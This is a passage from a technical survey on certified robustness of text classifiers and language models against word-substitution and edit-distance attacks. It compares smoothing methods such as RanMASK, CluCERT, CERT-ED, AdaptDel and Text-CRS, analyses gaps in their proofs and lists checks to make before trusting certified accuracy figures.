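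- the adversary replaces the important word, f mislabels all 84 copies that show the new one, and the correct label is left with 95 of 210 votes, or 0.452.

With two labels, the wrong one wins. The rule without β computes 0.852 − 0.4 = 0.452 and correctly refuses the certificate.

To justify the approximation, Zeng and colleagues chose 200 sets of changed positions at random for each text and found that the average β was almost exactly p. Every masked copy shows the same number of words, so each is equally likely to show at least one of the randomly chosen positions. The average of β over all possible choices is therefore p, and the comparison measured only sampling noise. But an adversary picks the positions that matter most to the classifier, where β can be much higher than average.

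### RanMASK's published results

The tests used RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, with 1,000 texts from each collection, 5,000 masked copies per certificate and an error rate of 5 percent. Zeng and colleagues report the median number of certified words, counting misclassified texts as failures. The last column below shows the most changes the theorem could certify for a text of typical length (43 words for AG News and 19 for SST-2), even if f labelled every masked copy correctly.

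| Collection | Share of words masked | Accuracy on unaltered text | Published median | Most the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 0 |
| AG News | 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 1 |
| AG News | 75% | 93.9% | 3 | 2 |
| AG News | 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 6 |
| SST-2 | 30% | 92.4% | 1 | 0 |
| SST-2 | 80% | 81.4% | 2 | 2 |

Several published medians are higher than the theorem permits. With 40 percent of the words masked, a changed word stays visible in 60 percent of the copies, so the theorem can never guarantee the correct label more than 40 percent of the votes. The printed algorithm may explain this. It starts with d = 0, adds 1 each time the test succeeds, and returns d when the test fails, which is one more than the last number that passed. If the experiments followed it, every median is one too high. The best result on AG News would then be four words instead of five, and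 using p in place of β may have inflated even the corrected figure.

Neither error affects the basic method. Anyone with the vote counts could apply the rule p − Δ > 0.5 and get valid certificates, though they would probably cover fewer words.

On SST-2, masking 90 percent of the words reduced accuracy to 49.6 percent, no better than guessing between two labels. The sentiment of a short sentence often depends on one or two words, and most masked copies hide them. News topics are easier to recognise from a few scattered words.

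### Masking words or masking pieces

When substitutes have different numbers of tokens, the guarantee depends on whether the program masks words or tokens. Zeng and colleagues define masking on words, so the length h counts words, and a single mask token replaces each hidden word. Hiding "strength" therefore gives the same input as hiding "robustness".

A program that tokenizes first and then masks every piece would give different inputs:

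| Text | One mask per word | One mask per piece |
|---|---|---|
| its strength surprised everyone | its, mask, surprised, everyone | its, mask, surprised, everyone |
| its robustness surprised everyone | its, mask, surprised, everyone | its, mask, mask, surprised, everyone |

In the last column, the number of masks depends on which word the adversary chose, and every later token moves by one position. The classifier could return "positive" after one mask and "negative" after two. Step 2 of the proof then fails, because even copies that mask the changed word can get a different label.

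Masking word pieces independently is no better. The program might then hide "robust" and leave "ness" visible, and the altered text has more pieces to choose from than the original. Zeng and colleagues' description does not mention word pieces, so anyone relying on their certificates for multi-token synonyms should check that the software masks whole words before tokenizing. A simple test is to mask a one-token word in a sentence, then mask a two-token synonym in its place, and check that the token sequences match.

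### CluCERT's word filter

*CluCERT*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, extends masking to large language models. It works in four stages:

1. A language model ranks the words of the text by importance, and a filter keeps the top L.
2. The program selects random positions in the shortened text and puts similar words there, producing 1,000 variants.
3. It groups the variants by meaning and discards all but the largest group.
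4. A language model labels the remaining variants, and the majority decides.

The table gives the average number of certified words, with GPT-3.5 as the classifier. SelfDenoise is an earlier method in which a language model fills in the masked words. GSM8K is a collection of arithmetic problems. The two older methods used the same word filter.

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
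| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

It was also about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise, mainly because it takes synonyms from a dictionary and word vectors instead of generating them with a language model.

The certificate covers changes to the shortened text, not to the text the adversary edits. In one of the paper's examples, the filter cuts a sentence about an airline to eleven words: "The response delayed flights was thoughtful and showed genuine concern passengers". It drops "airline's", originally the second word. If the adversary replaces "thoughtful" with "polite" and the language model then ranks "airline's" above "passengers", the shortened text becomes "The airline's response delayed flights was polite and showed genuine concern".

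The filtered text again has eleven words, but ten of the eleven positions now hold a different word. The adversary made only one substitution, yet a certificate for three or four changed positions does not cover the result. The guarantee therefore does not hold when a substitution changes which words the filter removes. It would hold if the filter handled each word separately and always treated a word and its substitutes the same way. A language model that ranks all the words of a text together is not guaranteed to do this.

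The second stage has a similar gap. *CluCERT* proves its bound by assuming that two texts give identical variants whenever the program replaces every word where they differ. That is true if the replacements depend only on the visible words. In the paper's illustration, however, the program replaces words with their synonyms, such as "travel" for "flights" and "care" for "concern". If the adversary has changed "flights" to "departures", the program draws from a different list. A valid proof would then need to take into account how much the lists overlap, as SAFER does.

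Discarding the smaller groups also invalidates the bound, which only limits changes in the vote over all variants. Suppose 510 of 1,000 variants form a positive group and 490 a negative one. Filtering discards the negative group, so the vote is unanimously positive. If a substitution moves 20 variants from the positive group to the negative one, the sizes become 490 and 510, and the filtered vote is unanimously negative. Filtering has turned a shift of two percentage points into one of 100. *CluCERT* also replaces an unknown factor in its bound with p, the same approximation that can give false certificates in RanMASK.

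The averages in the table have therefore not been shown to be guarantees against word substitutions. The attack tests in the same paper still provide evidence about ordinary robustness. On AG News, for instance, the TextBugger attack succeeded against 29.8 percent of the texts with CluCERT and 47.1 percent with RanMASK.

### The price of a vote

At ten milliseconds per variant, 5,000 variants take 50 seconds, and certifying 1,250 reviews one variant at a time would take more than 17 hours. A graphics card can process many variants together, but the total computation stays the same. Bound propagation on Jia and colleagues' small networks took only five seconds for 1,000 reviews.

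The deployed classifier also has to run on many random variants of each text and take a vote. RanMASK uses 1,000 variants per prediction, which would take a BERT-style model ten seconds at the same speed. A large language model can generate its answer in less time, so smoothing can cancel the speed advantage that made the smaller network attractive.

Using fewer votes makes the deployed prediction less reliable. A certificate guarantees only that the correct label has a probability above 0.5 on the altered text. If that probability is 0.51, a vote over 1,000 variants still gives the wrong answer about one time in four. A carefully designed system would decline to answer when the vote is close.

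The error rate δ applies to a single test. With δ = 0.01, repeating the test ten times with fresh samples and keeping the best result could raise the chance of a false certificate to nearly 10 percent.

The guarantee also applies only to the vote, so anyone who runs BERT just once on the altered text to save time loses it. SAFER's bound still holds if the vote is replaced with an average of scores between 0 and 1, such as label probabilities, but not if it is replaced with an average of BERT's raw scores, which have no fixed range.

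Zeng and colleagues found that attack results depend greatly on whether the classifier counts votes or averages raw scores. With SAFER on AG News, BERT kept 78.6 percent accuracy under TextFooler when it counted votes, but only 26.1 percent when it averaged scores. They attribute the difference to TextFooler's method of picking words, which relies on small changes in the scores that a nearly unanimous vote hides. The 78.6 percent may therefore reflect the attack's difficulties more than the classifier's robustness, and an attack designed for voting classifiers could lower it.

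## What do edit-distance guarantees say about a word substitution?

An edit-distance guarantee covers a word substitution if the substitution takes no more edits than the certified radius allows. One edit inserts, deletes or replaces one unit of text, so the guarantee applies to texts of different lengths. The number of edits depends on the unit. Replacing "strength" with "robustness" takes one edit if the units are words, two if they are BERT's tokens and nine if they are characters.

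### Deleting units at random

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) proposed a smoothing method with an edit-distance guarantee. The method deletes each unit of a text independently with probability p, runs the base classifier on the rest, and takes a vote over many such copies. Like other smoothing methods, and unlike LipsLev, it works with any classifier. Unlike masking, random deletion doesn't show how many units are missing.

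The method only deletes units, but the certificate also covers insertions and replacements. Suppose the altered text is missing *a* of the original units and contains *b* new ones. The remaining units appear in both texts in the same order.

1. Random deletion removes all a lost units from the original with probability p^a. What is left is a random selection of the shared units.
2. It removes all b new units from the altered text with probability p^b. What is left is again a random selection of the shared units, with the same probabilities.
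3. Let μ be the probability that a copy of the original gets the correct label. Wrongly labelled copies make up 1 − μ of all copies, so they make up at most (1 − μ)/p^a of the copies in step 1.
4. The base classifier gives identical copies the same label. On the altered text, the correct label therefore has a probability of at least

p^b · (1 − (1 − μ)/p^a)

If the adversary replaces r units one for one, then a = b = r, and the bound becomes p^r − (1 − μ). Among all combinations of r edits, replacements are the worst case. With two labels, the prediction is safe as long as this bound exceeds 0.5, which gives the certified radius

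r = ⌊ log(1.5 − μ) / log p ⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For example, let p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95. After five edits the correct label still has a probability of at least 0.590 − 0.05 = 0.540. After six, the bound is 0.531 − 0.05 = 0.481, so the radius is 5.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, extended the formula to more than two labels. If μ′ is the probability of the runner-up, the radius is

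r = ⌊ log((2 + μ′ − μ)/2) / log p ⌋

With p = 0.9, μ = 0.80 and μ′ = 0.05, this gives a radius of 4. The formula for two labels would give only 3.

Even with a unanimous vote (μ = 1), the radius is limited to 6 at a deletion rate of 90 percent, 13 at 95 percent and 68 at 99 percent. A larger radius requires a higher deletion rate, so the classifier has to work on a smaller part of the text.

The RS-Del experiments tested this on a malware classifier that reads programs as sequences of bytes. With 99.5 percent of the bytes deleted, accuracy was 96.5 percent, compared with 98.9 percent without smoothing. The median radius was 137 bytes, one below the maximum of 138, so the vote must have been almost unanimous for at least half of the programs.

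### Words or tokens as the unit

The proof works for any unit. For malware, Huang and colleagues suggest grouping bytes into machine instructions. CERT-ED defines the units by an "adversary's tokenizer", which can differ from the model's own, and its experiments split the text at spaces. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the method, splits the text into words, deletes some of them, joins the rest into a string and then passes it to the tokenizer of RoBERTa, the base classifier.

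Because deletion comes before tokenization, the number of tokens in a synonym doesn't matter. Splitting at spaces makes "well-made" one word. Replacing "buy" with "pick up" takes two edits, one replacement and one insertion. SAFER and RanMASK cannot cover this change because it alters the number of words.

If the units are tokens, replacing a word of m tokens with one of n tokens takes at most max(m, n) edits. The adversary replaces as many tokens as the shorter word has and inserts or deletes the rest. The substitution takes fewer edits if the words share tokens. For example, turning "robust" into "robustness" takes only one insertion.

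A radius of r tokens therefore guarantees ⌊r/k⌋ substitutions if no word or substitute has more than k tokens. For a radius of 5, the two units compare as follows:

| Most tokens in any word or substitute | Substitutions guaranteed, radius of 5 tokens | Substitutions guaranteed, radius of 5 words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 0 | 5 |

The token column assumes that every substitution requires the maximum number of token edits. A program given the substitute sets could add up the actual number of edits instead, and most English substitutes in Kokosinskii and Arefyev's data have only one token.

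It could also skip the radius and use the bound with a and b directly, which helps when substitutes are shorter than the original words. With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95 again, the results are:

| Substitutions | Token edits | Lower bound for the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| One one-token word becomes a four-token word | 4 | 0.620 |
| Two one-token words become four-token words | 8 | 0.404 |
| Two four-token words become one-token words | 8 | 0.716 |
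| Three four-token words become one-token words | 12 | 0.600 |

The last two rows are safe although they lie far outside the radius of 5. This follows from the published theorem, but nobody seems to have applied it to synonym lists.

A substitution can take more than max(m, n) edits in two cases. First, if the tokenizer forms superwords, the substitution can also change the tokens of neighbouring words. Second, if the program cuts a text to BERT's maximum length before deleting tokens, a synonym with more tokens pushes other tokens off the end. Deleting first avoids this and usually makes cutting unnecessary, since a 90 percent deletion rate shortens a text of 2,000 tokens to about 200.

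Words are a better unit than tokens for certifying word substitutions. The guarantee needs no conversion from tokens to words, and the classifier never receives a word fragment such as "##ness" without the "robust" that precedes it.

### Any replacement word

These certificates allow the adversary to replace a word with any other word, not just a listed synonym. Huang and colleagues illustrate the drawback with the sentence "He likes cat", which one edit turns into "He hates cat". A sentiment classifier with a certified radius of 1 for the first sentence must give both sentences the same label, so it gets one of them wrong.

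The certificates also allow too few changed words to cover the full perturbation set B(x), which requires a radius at least as large as the number of words that have substitutes. For 20 such words, the deletion rate must be above 96.6 percent even if the vote is unanimous. That would leave about eight words of an average 231-word IMDB review. SAFER can cover changes to all the words at once because it only allows replacements from its list.

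The CERT-ED paper reports how many texts each certificate covers, assuming a vocabulary of 50,265 words. For IMDB at a deletion rate of 90 percent, the median is about 10^14.5, compared with 10^31 for Jia and colleagues' perturbation sets. The two sets contain different texts, so their sizes don't show how much of one the other covers. Most of the texts in the edit-distance set contain one or two words that make no sense in context, and none differs from the original in more than a few places.

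### CERT-ED on reviews, news and email

Huang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on randomly shortened texts from five collections. They used 1,000 copies per prediction, another 4,000 per certificate and an error rate of 5 percent. The next table shows how the deletion rate affected results on film reviews and SpamAssassin emails. Without smoothing, RoBERTa's accuracy was 93.5 percent on the reviews and 98.0 percent on the emails.

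| Deletion rate | Largest possible radius | IMDB accuracy | IMDB median radius | SpamAssassin accuracy | SpamAssassin median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 89.6% | 1 | 97.8% | 3 |
| 90% | 6 | 88.3% | 2 | 97.8% | 6 |
| 95% | 13 | 85.6% | 3 | 97.8% | 10 |
| 99% | 68 | 68.0% | 6 | 84.2% | 25 |

Reviews and emails have almost the same average length, so the difference comes from the task. As with RanMASK, sentiment is hard to recognise from a few scattered words. Short texts are also hard to classify. On AG News, with 38 words per text, deleting 99 percent of the words reduced accuracy to 25 percent, no better than guessing among the four topics.

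At a deletion or masking rate of 90 percent, CERT-ED was more accurate than RanMASK on four of the five collections, with a median radius at least as large. On the fifth, AG News, RanMASK had a median radius of 4 and CERT-ED had 3. Zeng and colleagues had reported a median of 5 for RanMASK at this masking rate. The lower figure of 4 is consistent with the suspicion that their printed algorithm counts one word too many, although the two experiments also differ in other ways.

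Deletion also saves time because it shortens the base classifier's inputs. Certifying an IMDB review took 3.3 seconds with CERT-ED and 13.3 seconds with RanMASK on the same type of graphics card.

TextFooler usually changes more words than these radii allow. It reduced the accuracy of unprotected RoBERTa on AG News to 22.1 percent, compared with 48.5 percent for RanMASK and 56.1 percent for CERT-ED. RanMASK did better than CERT-ED against Clare, an attack that also inserts words, with 77.3 percent accuracy compared with 67.9. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the ten-minute limit per text, in which Clare could try about twice as many altered texts against CERT-ED because it responds faster.

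### A deletion rate that depends on length

A fixed deletion rate leaves 46 words of a 460-word review but only five of a 50-word one. AdaptDel therefore deletes more from longer texts. For a text of n words, its deletion rate is

the larger of p_min and 1 − k/n

where k is chosen so that a text of average length gets the rate p_min. For IMDB, with p_min = 0.9, k is 23. Reviews of up to about 230 words have a rate of 90 percent, and longer ones keep about 23 words on average. For a review of 460 words the rate is 95 percent, which raises the largest possible radius from 6 to 13.

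A one-for-one word substitution does not change n, so both texts have the same deletion rate and the earlier formula still applies. An insertion changes the rate, so the two texts produce the shared copies with different probabilities. A lower deletion rate, for example, makes the altered text more likely to produce copies with many words. The proof assumes the worst case, in which all the base classifier's mistakes are on the copies whose probability increases most. The certifier repeats this calculation for every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements, which takes less than 5 percent of the running time.

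A variant called AdaptDel+ divides the texts into groups by length and searches for the best number of words to keep in each group. This search takes 8 to 12 hours per collection on one graphics card. The table compares the methods' accuracy on unaltered texts and their mean radius. CERT-ED uses 90 percent deletion, and AdaptDel uses p_min = 0.9. LUN is a collection of reliable and unreliable news articles, and the Yelp task has five labels.

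| Collection | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 58.6%, radius 0.75 | 57.0%, radius 0.99 | 56.2%, radius 0.77 |
| IMDB | 88.3%, radius 2.35 | 88.0%, radius 2.86 | 88.1%, radius 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 97.8%, radius 5.03 | 97.7%, radius 6.25 | 96.9%, radius 12.35 |
| LUN | 98.2%, radius 4.94 | 97.9%, radius 5.65 | 95.1%, radius 10.69 |

AdaptDel increased the mean radius by 14 to 32 percent with little loss of accuracy. AdaptDel+ more than doubled it on two collections, and Huang and colleagues report that the median number of texts covered grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Much of that gain comes from deleting more words, not from adapting to length. On SpamAssassin, CERT-ED covers a median of 10^39 texts at a fixed deletion rate of 90 percent and 10^67 at 95 percent, compared with 10^73 for AdaptDel+. The advantage of AdaptDel+ over the 95 percent version is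 therefore about six orders of magnitude, and the 95 percent version is slightly more accurate.

Reimplementing AdaptDel's certification algorithm as printed would give radii that are one too high, because it returns the first radius that fails. The experiments cannot have used this version, because the mean radius on IMDB was 0.34 with p_min = 0.5, and the printed version would return at least 1 for nearly every correctly classified review.

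### Noise on BERT's token vectors

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) certifies four word operations with a different method. It pads or cuts every text to the same number of positions, n, and describes each operation by which positions move and which vectors change.

| Operation | Random change | What the certificate limits |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | Replaces words with synonyms, favouring close ones | The sum of the synonyms' ranks |
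| Reordering | Shuffles words within groups | The total distance that words move |
| Insertion | Shuffles the whole text and adds Gaussian noise to the vectors | The distance moved and the size of the vector changes |
| Deletion | Shuffles the whole text and turns some vectors into padding | The distance moved and the number of words deleted |

For substitution, a synonym's rank is its place in a list sorted by similarity to the original word. If the ranks in a 50-word sentence can total at most 200, the adversary can replace every word with any of its four closest synonyms.

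With BERT, the noise acts after tokenization, on the 768-number vector that the embedding layer produces for each token. But the definition of synonym substitution treats words and tokens as the same thing and requires the original and changed texts to have the same length. The substitution certificate therefore doesn't cover replacing "strength" with "robustness", which adds a token.

The ranks cause another problem, even for one-token synonyms. The proof treats them as positions on a line that a word and its synonyms share, but each word has its own ranked list. Suppose "superb" is on the list for "excellent" but not on the list for "good". If the adversary replaces "good" with its closest synonym, "excellent", the rank is only 1, so the theorem assumes that the probabilities of the variants hardly change. But the replacement makes variants with "superb" possible for the first time. The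 proof in *CluCERT* has the same gap.

Zhang and colleagues note that the insertion certificate applies to all four operations, so it could in principle cover a synonym with an extra token. It limits the Euclidean size of the vector changes to

σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where σ is the strength of the noise, p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the top two labels, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 1, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the limit is 2.33. For BERT, a limit of 2 covers only about 53 percent of random insertions, even when the inserted word is one of the five closest to the word whose vector it replaces. Whether a synonym is covered therefore depends on where its pieces happen to lie in the embedding space.

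The limit on movement is stricter still. If a text fills all 50 positions, inserting a word at the front moves 49 words by one place each. The proof also moves the last position 49 places to the front, which brings the total to 98 places. The published limit is never more than n, which is 50 here. Huang and colleagues conclude that for texts of more than two words, the insertion and deletion certificates don't guarantee robustness to even one arbitrary edit.

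That conclusion follows from the published limit, but the limit is stricter than necessary. A complete shuffle makes every order equally likely, whatever the original order, so moving vectors around cannot affect the vote. A better proof could drop the condition on moving vectors, as long as the vectors do not already contain position embeddings. If they do, an insertion also changes the vector of every later token. Either way, the limit on the size of the vector changes would remain.

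On IMDB with BERT and weak noise, Text-CRS reports certified accuracies of 89.6 percent for substitution, 92.2 for reordering, 90.8 for insertion and 91.4 for deletion. SAFER scored 86.4 percent on substitution in the same test. These figures have no minimum radius, so they apparently include texts whose radius is too small to cover a single changed word. Accuracy falls as the required radius grows.

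### Token-level bounds for large language models

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives smoothing bounds for attacks that make a language model produce harmful or wrong output. One version randomly replaces tokens of the prompt with others from the vocabulary. Its certificates cover an average of 2.02 replaced tokens or 6.41 tokens appended to the prompt.

The proof works by finding the worst possible base classifier, much as AdaptDel's does. For example, with a vocabulary of ten tokens, each token might stay as it is with probability 0.25 and otherwise become a random one of the ten. If the adversary changes a single token from A to B, that position holds B with probability 0.075 in a variant of the original prompt and 0.325 in a variant of the altered prompt.

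If the base classifier is right on 95 percent of the original's variants, its error rate rises most when all its mistakes are on variants with B. The substitution makes those variants 0.325/0.075, or about 4.3, times as likely, so the error rate rises from 0.05 to at most 0.217, and the correct answer keeps a probability of at least 0.783. SAFER's simpler argument subtracts the largest possible shift, 0.25, and guarantees only 0.70. Finding the worst case is a knapsack problem. The mistakes have a fixed total probability on the original prompt, and the solver places them where they gain the most probability on the altered one.

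A limit of two replaced tokens covers substitutions for two one-token words, or for one two-token word, if each substitute has as many tokens as the original. It generally does not cover a synonym that adds a token, because the bound compares the prompts position by position, and an extra token can change the token at nearly every later position. The bound for added tokens doesn't cover this case either, because it only applies to tokens added at the end of the prompt. An edit-distance bound would count the same change as one replacement and one insertion.

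Many attacks on language models search directly for tokens, but a deployed system usually receives text and tokenizes it again. The new tokens can differ from those the attack chose, as Liu and colleagues found with BERT-style word pieces. An attack that replaces two tokens can therefore change the number of tokens the model receives. To apply a token-level certificate, a program has to tokenize the original and altered texts as the deployed system does and compare the two token sequences.

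## What should be checked before a certified accuracy figure is trusted?

SAFER certified 87.35 percent of IMDB film reviews with BERT. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) certified 61.52 percent on the same collection, also with BERT. The two certificates cover different classifiers and adversaries, so the lower figure is not necessarily the weaker result.

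| | SAFER | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier covered | A vote over random variants | Ordinary BERT |
| Words the adversary may replace | Every word with a synonym | At most three |
| Substitutes per word | All words above a similarity limit | At most five |
| Error rate | 1 percent | None |

A certified figure also depends on how good the proof is, so a higher figure does not necessarily mean that the classifier is harder to fool. AdaptDel, for example, has larger certified radii than CERT-ED, but when Huang and colleagues ran five attacks on both, their accuracy was broadly the same, and the differences were often within the margin of error.

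### How dropping substitutes raises the score

Suppose BERT classifies 90 of 100 sentences correctly, and a sound method certifies 60 of them against a full list of synonyms. Someone then removes every substitute that has a different number of tokens from the original word and runs the method again. The method now certifies 75 sentences, although BERT has not changed.

Certified accuracy rises because the filter can remove the only substitute that changes a prediction. If the margin for "its strength surprised everyone" is 1.4 when "power" replaces "strength" and −0.3 when "robustness" does, removing "robustness" is enough to certify the sentence.

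An attack that uses the full list can reveal the problem. If it changes the prediction for 22 of the 90 correctly classified sentences, robust accuracy on the full list is at most 68 percent, so the attack has broken at least seven of the 75 certified sentences.

Applying the same filter to every classifier does not make a comparison fair:

| Classifier | Certified, full list | Certified, filtered list |
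|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 75% |
| B | 65% | 70% |

Classifier B is better on the full list, but A is better on the filtered one. If A and B use different tokenizers, the filter removes different words for each, so the two filtered scores cover different sets of sentences.

### Six checks

1. Which classifier does the certificate cover? It may be the original BERT, a retrained version, a smoothed classifier or a small network behind an encoder. In Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, for example, the proofs cover a two-layer network that receives its input from Sentence-BERT, but not Sentence-BERT itself.
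2. Which substitutes did the researchers remove? A paper should state the rule and the share of substitutes it removed. Casadio and colleagues compare 16 earlier papers by data, type of change, network, training and guarantee, but their tables do not show how each paper handled substitutes with a different number of tokens.
3. Is the unit a word, a token or a character? A radius of five means something different for each. Terms such as "word-level tokens", which Sun and Ruan (2023), in *TextVerifier*, use for the units of a text, leave this open. In their case the method settles it, because it replaces whole words and runs the classifier on the result.
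4. How many words may change? With at most three replacements, 61.52 percent of Yang and colleagues' IMDB reviews were robust. When the adversary could replace up to a quarter of the words, their attack succeeded on 89.9 percent of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly, so at most 10.1 percent of those were robust.
5. Is the guarantee probabilistic? The smoothing papers in Casadio and colleagues' comparison use error rates from 0.1 to 5 percent and between 5,000 and 30,050 samples. Casadio and colleagues call an error rate of 0.01 percent typical, but the lowest rate in their own table is ten times that.
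6. Did the researchers shorten long inputs? Sun and Ruan limited IMDB inputs to a length of 50, while the average review has 215 words. Their results therefore say little about a classifier that reads whole reviews.

Papers also differ in which inputs the percentage counts. *CluCERT* defines certified accuracy at δ changed words as the share of inputs with a certified radius of at least δ. The formula does not include the correct label, so misclassified inputs count unless the program gives them no radius. If 70 of 100 inputs have a large enough radius but the classifier gets four of them wrong, only 66 percent are both correct and certified. Bouri and colleagues instead leave misclassified inputs out of the total.

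Small samples also add uncertainty. A result of 60 percent has a margin of error of about seven percentage points with 200 texts and about two with 2,000 texts, the number *CluCERT* uses per collection.

### Do the substitutes preserve meaning?

A certificate's relevance depends on its list of substitutes. Hauser and colleagues concluded that 96 to 99 percent of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning, but they asked people to judge individual substitutions rather than whole attacked texts. They collected 100 substitutions from each of four attacks and showed each one with a few words of context. People rated whether the change preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), and a substitution counted as valid if its average score was at least 5 ("somewhat agree").

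Hauser and colleagues also estimated how many complete attacks were valid, counting a text as valid only if every substitution in it was valid. For TextFooler, 24 percent of single substitutions scored above 5. If the judgements are independent, a text with two substitutions has a 5.8 percent chance (0.24²) of being valid, and a text with three has a 1.4 percent chance. Averaging over the number of words that TextFooler changed gave about 4 percent. Independence is a simplification, but Hauser and colleagues expect the true share to be even lower, because readers are less likely to accept a text with several changes.

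Whether the original label is still correct after the substitutions matters more for a certificate, and the evidence on this is less damning. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to label reviews as positive or negative, including reviews altered by nine attacks. The table compares the two studies on the four attacks they share. PWWS takes its substitutes from WordNet, a database of word meanings and synonyms, while BERT-Attack and BAE use a BERT model to generate them.

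| Attack | Single substitutions scoring above 5, Hauser and colleagues | Altered reviews labelled correctly, Dyrmishi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% |

Participants labelled 88.8 percent of unaltered reviews correctly, so TextFooler's changes made little difference to their accuracy. BAE's changes brought it close to chance. Both studies rank the attacks in the same order, but a substitution can change the meaning of a sentence and still leave the review clearly positive.

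*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) recommends asking people whether the meaning is preserved rather than whether two texts are "similar", since they may call texts similar just because only a few words differ.

The number of judges who must agree also affects how many altered texts count as keeping their original label. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) kept an altered text only if at least four of five annotators gave it the original label, and only about 10 percent passed. Under that rule, a text would pass only 57 percent of the time if each annotator independently had a 72 percent chance of choosing the original label, the average in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study. The *Adversarial GLUE* collection also included typing errors and rewritten sentences. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*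 (2025), judges found that just 7 percent of the altered texts preserved the original meaning, but that attack could delete words as well as replace them.

*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) shows that many bad substitutes are synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. WordNet lists "commend" as a synonym of "recommend" in the sense of praising something, and "urge" in the sense of pushing for it. Only "commend" fits "I highly recommend it", but PWWS considers both because it mixes the synonyms for all senses. When PWWS replaced 26,600 words in news articles, about 20 percent of the substitutes matched the intended sense and 75 percent belonged to a different one.

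Word vectors did worse by this standard. Chiang and Lee took the 30 nearest neighbours of each replaced word, in the kind of vector space that SAFER and Jia and colleagues also use. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were WordNet synonyms in the right sense, and another 1.01 were synonyms in the wrong sense. About 27 were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the word.

Filtering by similarity did not solve the problem. Word vectors were good at separating synonyms from antonyms but poor at separating the right sense of a word from the wrong one. Sentence vectors were even less useful. Replacing up to ten words of a text with random common words still left its similarity to the original at roughly 0.8 or more, and the minimum similarity that attacks require is often about 0.85 or lower.

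These results are a reason for caution about certification lists, but they do not measure the lists directly. Jia and colleagues keep only eight neighbours and remove those that make a sentence improbable. Attacks also select the substitutes that fool a classifier, and these may be worse than the average word on the list.

### What a generous list costs

A certificate can still be useful if many words on the list are bad substitutes. Let V(x, i) be the set of valid substitutes for word i, and suppose the larger set S(x, i) contains them all. Then every sentence made from valid substitutes is in B(x), so a certificate for B(x) covers it.

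A classifier that fails on B(x) may still be robust to sensible substitutions, because the sentence it misclassifies may be one that nobody would write. Sun and Ruan found that BERT changed its prediction for "an hour and a half of joyful solo performance" when "happier" replaced "joyful". If the substitution list includes "happier", no sound method can certify this sentence, even if BERT classifies it correctly with every sensible synonym.

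A substitution list can also contain words that reverse the correct label. A classifier can then be certified only if its prediction stays the same after the reversal, so training for high certified accuracy on such a list rewards incorrect predictions.

Longer substitute lists also make proofs harder. With four substitutes per word, a 20-word sentence has far too many variants to test. With Chiang and Lee's average of 0.22 valid substitutes per word, the same sentence would have about four substitutes and at most 16 variants, so testing them all would take a fraction of a second, however many tokens the substitutes have.

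But a list that strict would leave out many acceptable words. Chiang and Lee counted a word as a synonym only if WordNet listed it, and did not ask people to judge the rest. A certificate doesn't cover good synonyms missing from the list, so shortening the list to remove bad synonyms is a problem if it also excludes good ones. Removing multi-token words is a poor way to shorten it, because how a tokenizer splits a word doesn't affect whether the word fits.

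### Regions that contain few sentences

Methods that certify regions of vectors have a further problem, which Casadio and colleagues call the embedding gap. Most vectors do not represent any sentence, so a verifier can certify a region containing infinitely many vectors and still cover hardly any text.

Casadio and colleagues measured this on two tasks, recognising questions such as "Are you a robot?" and recognising medical questions. They represented each sentence as a point with 30 coordinates and drew a box around each point. They generated new variants of the sentences, mostly by changing characters and words, and counted how many fell inside any box.

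| Boxes | Robot questions: boxes verified | Robot questions: variants inside | Medical questions: boxes verified | Medical questions: variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cubes, ±0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Larger cubes, ±0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Boxes around altered versions of each sentence | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The small cubes for medical questions have the best verification rate in the table, but they contain only ten of 11,209 variants. Making a cube ten times as wide multiplies its volume by 10³⁰, because the cubes have 30 dimensions. The larger cubes contain far more variants, but the verifier can prove almost nothing about them.

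Boxes fitted to altered versions of a sentence are a better compromise. After Casadio and colleagues trained the network on such boxes and used more precise verifiers, the share of verified boxes rose to 45 percent for robot questions and 88 percent for medical ones. The shares of new variants that fall inside the boxes are still optimistic, because they include variants in boxes that failed verification and because the new variants came from the same kinds of automatic changes used to build the boxes.

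A verified region can also contain sentences that belong to a different class. For example, a language model reworded a question about whether the user was talking to a human as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer about the system's identity. If the new question's vector falls inside the region, the proof guarantees the wrong label for it.

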